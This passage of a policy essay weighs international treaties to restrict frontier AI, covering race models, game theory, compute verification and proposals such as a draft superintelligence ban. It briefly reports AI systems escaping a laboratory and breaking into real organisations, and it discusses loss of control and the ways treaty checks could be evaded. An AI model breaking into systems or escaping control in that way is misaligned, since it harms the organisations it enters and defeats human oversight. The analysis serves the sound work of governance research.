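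In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for thinking there is time. They distinguish the invention of a method from its spread into everyday use. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions decades to adapt. They therefore favor making society more resilient over keeping the technology in few hands.

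This account is convincing for hospitals and banks, but less so for a system that escapes from a laboratory, since Mythos 5 entered real systems without anyone adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an escaped system would still need money, machines and helpers to do anything catastrophic, and would face defenders equipped with AI. So their case depends on whether superhuman skill at computer-based work would quickly translate into power over the physical world, and we can learn little about that from the break-ins.

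A smaller disaster might provide the warning. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the dangerous systems will probably arrive before a disaster of that size, but on the panel's slower forecasts the disaster could well come first. The panellists disagreed about whether such events would lead to protective measures before anything worse happened.

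Governments and companies must also notice the warning. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August, after an earlier search had missed it. Such delays raise h, the chance in the treaty example that harm comes before anyone recognises the danger. Christiano adds that a late warning may be hard to use. He thinks that if a company builds a very powerful system and then holds it back, there is a good chance that somebody will steal it or the methods behind it. Slowing down would then be much harder.

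### What would restraint cost?

Modest cost is the hardest condition for AI risk to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists gains that its panel thinks rapid progress could bring, including over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't now eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. The same panel gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress.

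A rough calculation can compare the years of life lost to delay with those lost to extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have given each of them another ten years, a treaty that postpones it by five years would deprive people of 3 billion years of life. Extinction would deprive the 8 billion people alive today of about 320 billion years, using Bostrom's figure of about 40 remaining years per person. On this count, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one percentage point, and a thirty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by between five and six points.

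The calculation probably overstates the loss from a delay of a few years, since new treatments take time to test and many would never reach the poor. It understates the loss if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could extend lives by centuries, and it leaves out future generations, whose interests strongly favour caution. A treaty might also give up only part of the benefit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, though they accept that the halt could last decades.

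Three billion years of life is much less than 320 billion, but hardly anybody could say they cared little about it. AI risk therefore fails Rawls's condition as he stated it. It meets the condition only on Aldred's reading, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure has good reason to reject that reading. As with Golden Rice, the people most harmed by a delay may have no part in the decision.

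### Dangers of the treaty itself

The remedy could also go badly wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, have intelligence agencies search for AI chips, and restrict some kinds of research. A government could misuse those powers against critics or competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that keeping AI in few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

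But unrestricted AI could also threaten democracy. The panel's median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more backsliding pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Scher and colleagues think their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the current path. The evidence is too weak to be sure, and the answer would depend on who ran the inspections and who could overrule them.

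War is harder to assess, because force used to stop a dangerous technology can speed it up. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that states enforcing a ban should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and should fear a breach of the ban more than a conventional war. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is a loose precedent, although Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme in earnest.

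Leaving AI unregulated would not remove the danger of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals would sabotage any state that seems close to dominating through AI, even without a treaty. A treaty might calm such fears by giving states a way to check on each other. Neither the Osirak strike nor the theory of sabotage can show whether an AI treaty would make an attack more or less likely.

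### From a catastrophe to a treaty

Suppose we knew that building superintelligence would end in catastrophe. A state would still need to know whether anyone was about to build it, how much of the danger a treaty would remove, and whether another measure would do better. The first two questions can matter as much as the catastrophe itself. If B is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence during the period the treaty covers, M the chance that this ends in catastrophe, and T the share of that danger the treaty removes, then the treaty lowers the chance of catastrophe by

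B × M × T

before we subtract any dangers of its own. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence would be fatal, but puts B at 20% and T at 30%, expects a reduction of about 5 percentage points. Someone who puts M at only 20%, but B at 90% and T at 60%, expects about 11. The second person is far less worried about superintelligence and has twice as much reason to sign.

Scher and colleagues consider several alternatives, including licensing by national governments, helping defenders prepare early, a joint international project, and racing ahead while slowing opponents. They reject all of these because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so a regulator couldn't tell a safe one from a dangerous one. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. These are good reasons to doubt that one country could manage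 the danger. The argument about regulators also counts against the treaty, because parties that can't recognise a safe system won't know when to lift the ban.

Other measures could still buy time or reduce the danger. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect their systems from theft, and they could begin doing so without a treaty. Governments can also act alone. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. To show that a treaty is the best remedy, its supporters have to compare it with a combination of such steps rather than with doing nothing.

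Advocates of a binding commitment must also explain why states need it now. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes a deal harder, since AI chips will spread, supply chains will become less concentrated and AI may start improving itself. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The subtitle of Patel's discussion gives one reason, that people "still won't understand what's at stake". If Erdil's dates are right, waiting a few years adds little direct danger, though states could still lose the chance to monitor the chips.

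The fastest forecasts aren't a straightforward argument for a treaty either. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to move from a framework convention to a protocol with limits, and the limits did not apply until 1989. If an AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, a treaty negotiated at that pace will be too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement.

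## Could states keep a binding limit on AI?

A state that signs an AI treaty and believes the technology is dangerous may still be tempted to cheat if it thinks whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a lasting lead. Whether a limit would hold depends on how strong that temptation is and whether other states would detect cheating in time.

### Why racing makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.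 When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

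s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as the number of rivals grows. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its own carelessness, but cutting a precaution improves its chances as much as ever.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

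| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm here because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader cuts them when it sees a rival close behind. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because a weak team that had to gamble is then less likely to win.

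This is awkward for a treaty, since inspectors who check a rival's data centres may also learn how far along the rival is. But the teams in the model can't agree to stop, so the model doesn't show whether information would help states keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Safety research can backfire too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, and find that states can take more risk with a technology when it is safer. In a simplified example, two equally advanced states can each deploy a cautious version of a technology or a powerful one. The powerful version always beats the cautious one, and if both states deploy the same version, each has an even chance of winning. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the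 loser's payoff by 0.3.

Suppose the cautious version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one 20%. If both states are cautious, each has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15, or about 0.17. A state that switched to the powerful version would be sure to win, but its expected loss from disaster would be 0.20. Both therefore stay cautious, provided each trusts the other to do so. If researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 10%, switching becomes worthwhile, both states switch, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The research makes disaster less likely than it was at the start only once the powerful version's risk is below 2%.

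If the states had been bitter enemies, the same research would have helped immediately. With the harm from losing set at 0.6, both would have used the powerful version from the beginning, so halving its danger would have halved the risk.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that a capable state slightly behind a bitter rival can be especially dangerous, because cutting corners is its only way to win. The shared risk may fall if that state catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a pact that could be self-enforcing. The trailing state gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

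### When winning would be fatal

Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher points out that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A state that believes this has different incentives than it does with nuclear weapons.

Suppose two states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one builds it, and does so safely, that state gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose 1,000. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

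| This state | Its rival | Winning is safe (p = 0) | Winning may be fatal (p = 20%) | Winning is certainly fatal (p = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Builds | Holds back | 100 | −120 | −1,000 |
| Holds back | Builds | −100 | −280 | −1,000 |
| Builds | Builds | 0 | −200 | −1,000 |

If winning is safe, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building, by 50 if its rival holds back and by 100 if its rival builds. If the chance that winning is fatal, p, is 20%, they are in a coordination game, where each does best to do what its rival does. The change happens at a p of about 4.5%, where the payoff from building alone, 100 − 1,100p, falls below the 50 that each state gets if both hold back. If both are certain that winning is fatal, neither can gain by building, whatever the other does.

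A moderately frightened state still needs considerable reassurance that its rival will hold back. At p = 5%, it should hold back only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will too. At p = 10%, it needs to be 60% sure, and at p = 20%, only 32%. Two governments could therefore both be frightened enough to prefer a treaty and still race, because each suspects that the other is not that frightened.

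If only one state believes in the danger, the treaty fails without some further incentive. Suppose the worried state puts p, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, at 20%, and its rival puts it at zero. The rival builds whatever the worried state does. The worried state expects this and estimates its own payoff at −200 if it builds too and −280 if it holds back, so it joins the race despite the risk.

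The worried state could instead persuade its rival with evidence, or pay it. If the worried state holds back, the rival gains 50 by building, so a payment or penalty worth more than 50 would remove its reason to build. The rival's restraint is worth 330 to the worried state, so the payment would be well worth making. But a rival that expects to be paid has a reason to appear more confident than it is.

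Analysts disagree about which column describes the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes it a "trust dilemma", a coordination game like the one at 20%. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

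The answer depends on what the two governments believe, which we can't learn from any of these models, and on how much a lead would be worth. If winning safely were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a state would be tempted to build at any p below about 48%, which is far higher than most experts' estimates of the danger.

### How AI compares with ozone, climate and biosafety

| | Ozone | Climate | Modified organisms | Frontier AI |
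| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key actors | A few large producers and consumers | Every large emitter | Each importing state, for itself | Mainly the United States and China, for now |
| Substitutes | Ready within years | Expensive at first, cheaper later | Ordinary crops | Existing AI, but no known safe superintelligence |
| Gain from cheating | Modest profits | The cost of the cuts | Little | Possibly a lasting lead over all rivals |
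| Penalties on outsiders | Trade restrictions | None under Kyoto | None, and trade law limits refusals | Loss of access to chips, sanctions |
| What the treaty measures | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Individual shipments | Computing used in training, an imperfect proxy |

AI looks most like ozone in the number of states that matter. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly everyone else. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the two countries could start a treaty on their own but would need others to sustain it. Each government would also have to control several companies that are racing one another.

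Countries that stayed out of an AI agreement would be easier to penalise than those that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. A coalition of chip exporters could refuse to supply them, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with non-parties. That would do little to keep the United States or China in the agreement, and their departure would matter most.

The case that states could keep a limit on AI is weaker on substitutes. The ozone treaty created a market for alternatives that chemists more or less knew how to make, but nobody can yet sell a safe version of the AI systems a treaty would prohibit. Parties could keep today's models, and specialised systems might supply some of the medical benefits.

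The largest difference from the ozone treaty is how much a cheater could gain. The foam makers who secretly used CFC-11 saved some money, and when scientists found them out, the Chinese government could still shut them down. A state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Trade penalties like those that held the ozone treaty together would then have little effect, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake. The limit would have to rely mostly on states' fear of the technology, along with inspections that caught cheating early.

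### What inspectors can check

The same two-state game shows how good inspections have to be. Suppose winning is safe and one state cheats while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival starts building too and the cheating state gets 0 instead of 100. Honesty is worth 50, so a state gains by cheating only if the chance of being caught in time is below 50%. If an undetected win were worth 1,000, inspectors would need to catch 95% of attempts in time. Fear of the technology lowers the requirement. With the original payoffs and p at 3%, which is too low to stop cheating by itself, an 18% chance of being caught in time is enough.

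Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it could cover the properties of a training run, safety tests, a model's measured abilities, its uses and the amount of computing power involved. Most proposals concentrate on computing power because it leaves physical evidence.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would therefore take 1,000 of these chips about a month. Sixteen chips, the most their proposal would let anyone keep outside monitored buildings, would need about five years.

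The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres. Many data centres don't train AI, and states can follow new chips from the factory because so few companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to find. Governments would have to combine sales records, intelligence, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers.

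Inspectors must also establish what the chips are doing. An operator may claim to use them only for inference (running a finished model), but most of the same chips can also train a new one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access to their data centres. Using chips that report their own location would require less access but more technical work.

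The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which compared inspection rules in 33 arms treaties, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, an average of a little over two per facility. A month-long AI training run could start and finish between visits, so an AI treaty would need continuous monitoring or records that operators can't alter unnoticed. The Centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

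Access is a political problem as well as a technical one. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes both numbers to how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than to seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspectors on the ground.

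Daley thinks AI could set off a similar spiral. The cluster that trains a commercial model may also serve the military, so the logs a country shares to prove compliance can also reveal how fast it could mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will withhold data. That leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating, so its rival's politicians will demand more access. Better analysis of the data can worsen the spiral because it exposes more secrets as well as more cheating.

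Others are more hopeful. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make promises credible without exposing state or company secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately assumes unfavourable technical and political conditions and still finds workable approaches, although it identifies severe political barriers to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

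These claims are most credible for companies and data centres that a state has declared. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the required tests, but nobody audits a hidden cluster. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six limited verification tasks. The results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a determined intelligence service.

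*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different check, in which states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This might help states keep promises about how they use AI, but it would not reveal an undeclared system built without the restriction.

### What weakens the checks

Even perfect records of computing power become less informative as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations can then produce a more capable model. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After five years, a model that once took 1,000 chips running for a month to train would take about four. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep that many chips outside monitored buildings, and they would require no approval for a run that small, which uses less than 10²² operations. Anyone could then legally train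 the model without being monitored. Every party could obey a limit fixed in operations while the models it allowed became steadily more dangerous.

The parties could keep lowering the limit, but the rules would then cover smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. That research can be done on a whiteboard, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. Kyoto's negotiators had an easier task in this respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it and however much technology improves.

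Open-weight models pose a different problem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy and adapt it. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly four and five times as much computing to train, respectively, as the proposed limit would allow. A treaty could prevent new models of that size, but it couldn't recall these. A developer can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues, more optimistically, that limits on American companies would therefore also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

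A violator could also split a training run among several companies or countries so that each part looked small. Inspectors might see every chip and still not realize that the parts belonged to one run. Models can also improve without a new training run. Some solve harder problems when they use more computing to work out each answer, so a model that complied with the limit when it was trained can become more capable afterwards. For these reasons, Daley considers training compute defensible to monitor in the near term but not a permanent measure of danger.

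### A closing window or a premature limit?

People who want an early limit argue that it will never be easier to enforce than now. Few states and companies lead the field, a handful of firms make the chips, and frontier training still needs buildings that are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect delay to erode these advantages. The race model partly supports the case for acting early, since adding teams in that model usually makes a disaster more likely.

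The balance between the leaders may matter as much as their number. Daley expects two rivals to accept monitoring when neither is sure that a lead would last, because each then values early warning of what the other is doing. A leader confident of permanent victory would refuse. A laggard may also refuse if the limit would keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The opportunity for a deal could therefore be lost if one side pulls ahead, even if nobody else joins the race.

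The opposing case is that states don't yet know what to limit. Scher and his colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they set their limit low for that reason. The same threshold uncertainty made cooperation collapse in the experiments with students. It also lets every government argue sincerely for a higher limit. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which examines California's law on frontier AI, describes the same problem inside one country. Making rules too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious danger.

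Even the right kind of regime is in dispute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared stopping the spread of advanced AI, allowing it under inspection, and giving one international body a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but found steps that would be useful under all three.

Both cases are strong, but they apply to different parts of a treaty. States lack the knowledge to decide where to set the limit, but they don't need it to compile a register of chips, which gets harder as more chips go missing. They could therefore start counting chips and testing inspection methods before they agree on the limit, as long as they accept that the register may be of little use if algorithms improve quickly. The think tank IFP recommends something similar, urging the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures to keep cooperation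 possible.

An international group of scientists spent two decades on that kind of preparation, developing and testing ideas that later went into the inspection system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley says preparation for AI can't take that long and proposes short rounds of testing by governments, companies and independent scientists. These could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

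## The proposed AI agreements and how they would be revised

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, and many other governments had called for humans to stay in control of it, but no treaty limited how capable a frontier model could be. The proposals range from a hotline to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and governments have shown most interest in the ones that would bind them least.

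### Channels and declarations

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI of every kind, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

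Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

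The channel could still matter a good deal in an emergency. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as Claude models broke into real organisations in 2026. China would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. Shared reports could also lower h, the chance in the treaty example that harm comes before anyone recognises the danger. But governments can't report incidents that nobody has noticed, and they may keep quiet about the ones they do notice to avoid revealing what their models can do.

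Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would count as "involved", and Bessent did not define a "major" action.

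Both states may well keep this promise, because few governments want a machine to start a war on its own. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call it a shallow agreement, since it requires little beyond what the two states would have done anyway. It also does not slow the race between them. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent, and Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

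Finland and Norway led a broader effort. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries as signatories, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability.

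*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the statement as a call for binding oversight, but the statement itself creates no legal obligation. A government could sign it and then explore nothing without breaking any law. The suggested institution would bring states together to talk, but it has no stated power to stop a project. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a signatory.

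Arrow and Fisher's result gives governments a reason to start with steps like these, which could help them learn more about the danger while leaving every later choice open. Talking may also reassure states that others want restraint, which is what they need in a coordination game. The Magdeburg experiments are a warning, though, because most students broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain.

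### From a compact to a convention

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the Finnish-Norwegian statement. But G20 leaders normally issue political declarations by consensus, so Trump's objection to global regulation could reduce the compact to general principles. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so slow negotiations may delay binding rules in Britain.

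A treaty would go further, at least in form. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that he also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or the UN body for telecommunications. Balakrishnan thought it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and compared the safeguards he wanted to brakes and traffic lights. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework.

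Supporters of a framework convention can appeal to the veil of uncertainty. Governments may find it easier to agree on voting rules, inspectors and help for poorer countries now, before they know who would lose most from a limit. They could add the limit once they knew where to set it, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals.

The climate record is less encouraging, since the 1992 convention never led to binding targets for every large emitter. Adding limits later may also take too long for AI. Negotiators could save time by including a modest first limit in the convention itself and letting the parties adjust it without new ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol does. That would make the convention more useful, but fewer states might join.

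States have already negotiated one binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

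The convention requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to seek a remedy. Each party must also consider whether to ban or pause some uses, but the decision is its own. The convention sets no limit on capability or computing power. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore do most of the work of building a superintelligence without putting its government in breach. The convention may do a great deal of good in courts, schools and welfare offices, but it is the clearest example of a binding AI agreement that does little to reduce the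 risk of extinction.

### The draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would bind states far more tightly. Its parties could not develop or deploy superintelligence, and would have to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

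| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, approved methods only, with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The separate limit for older models exists because no treaty can recall models that developers have already published. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site for each run in the middle band and approve it in writing. A technical body could exempt activities it judged safe, such as training medical tools or testing for dangers.

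Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, parties would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared site. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries use their intelligence agencies to do their own verification, and by requiring parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

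Countries outside the treaty would face heavy pressure to join. Member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in a member country.

The draft also allows force as a last resort. A party could sabotage, seize or bomb a facility, even in a state that had never joined, if it had credible evidence that someone was using the facility to develop superintelligence. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one on any ordinary reading. The promise not to retaliate also binds only the parties, so a country that stayed out would keep its rights.

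A government that follows maximin, or gives extra weight to the worst outcomes as Buchak suggests, has more reason to support this treaty than any other proposal here, provided the treaty makes extinction less likely. It might not, because the right to use force could turn a mistaken suspicion into a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues also describe their threshold numbers as best guesses, and a state that doubts them has less reason to make the sacrifice the treaty requires.

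They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and outline a path that starts with smaller steps. One is a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They also recommended an AI hotline between the two governments. The channel agreed in September 2026 resembles that part of their plan, but it doesn't mean either government intends to take the later steps.

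### Would it take a crisis?

In March 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, published an argument that only a crisis will make an agreement on AI possible. Nuclear history offers some support for this. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention requiring them to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It entered into force a month later.

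The 1986 convention required states to report accidents, but not to close any reactors. The smaller alarms of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. The Finnish-Norwegian statement mentions AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and it too calls for reporting and standards.

The argument that agreements come only after a crisis is also hard to test, because almost any agreement follows some event that people can later call a crisis. It can't be true of every kind of agreement, since the United States and China set up their incident channel without a disaster. It is more plausible for limits that require large sacrifices.

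If it is right about those, governments have a serious problem, because the first real crisis could be the catastrophe itself. Even a smaller crisis could set the two countries against each other if one country's model had harmed the other. Panicked governments might also accept a badly written treaty that they could not leave. The argument is therefore a good reason to draft and test an agreement in advance rather than wait. Scher and colleagues similarly want measures ready for when leaders decide to act.

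### Does international law already require action?

Some lawyers think that states already have a duty to act, whether or not they sign anything new. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Many experts think there is a non-trivial chance that AI will cause human extinction.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.
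3. Human rights law requires states to take active steps to protect the right to life.
4. States therefore have a duty to regulate AI in order to reduce the danger of extinction.

The surveys of AI researchers are enough to support the claim about experts, even though the estimates vary enormously.

Lawyers disagree much more about the legal status of precaution. The WTO panel in *EC-Biotech* declined to decide whether it was a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the principle as a guide to interpreting the climate treaties. All three cases concerned the environment or health, so courts would have to extend the principle to apply it to AI. If they did, they would most likely use a version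 close to Rio's, which leaves governments free to argue about cost.

The right to life is a stronger basis. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2018 that states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The committee also mentioned the precautionary approach, though in connection with the environment. But its comments are not binding, and governments could dispute whether a danger with no precedent is "reasonably foreseeable". China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so this duty would bind China only if it also exists under customary law.

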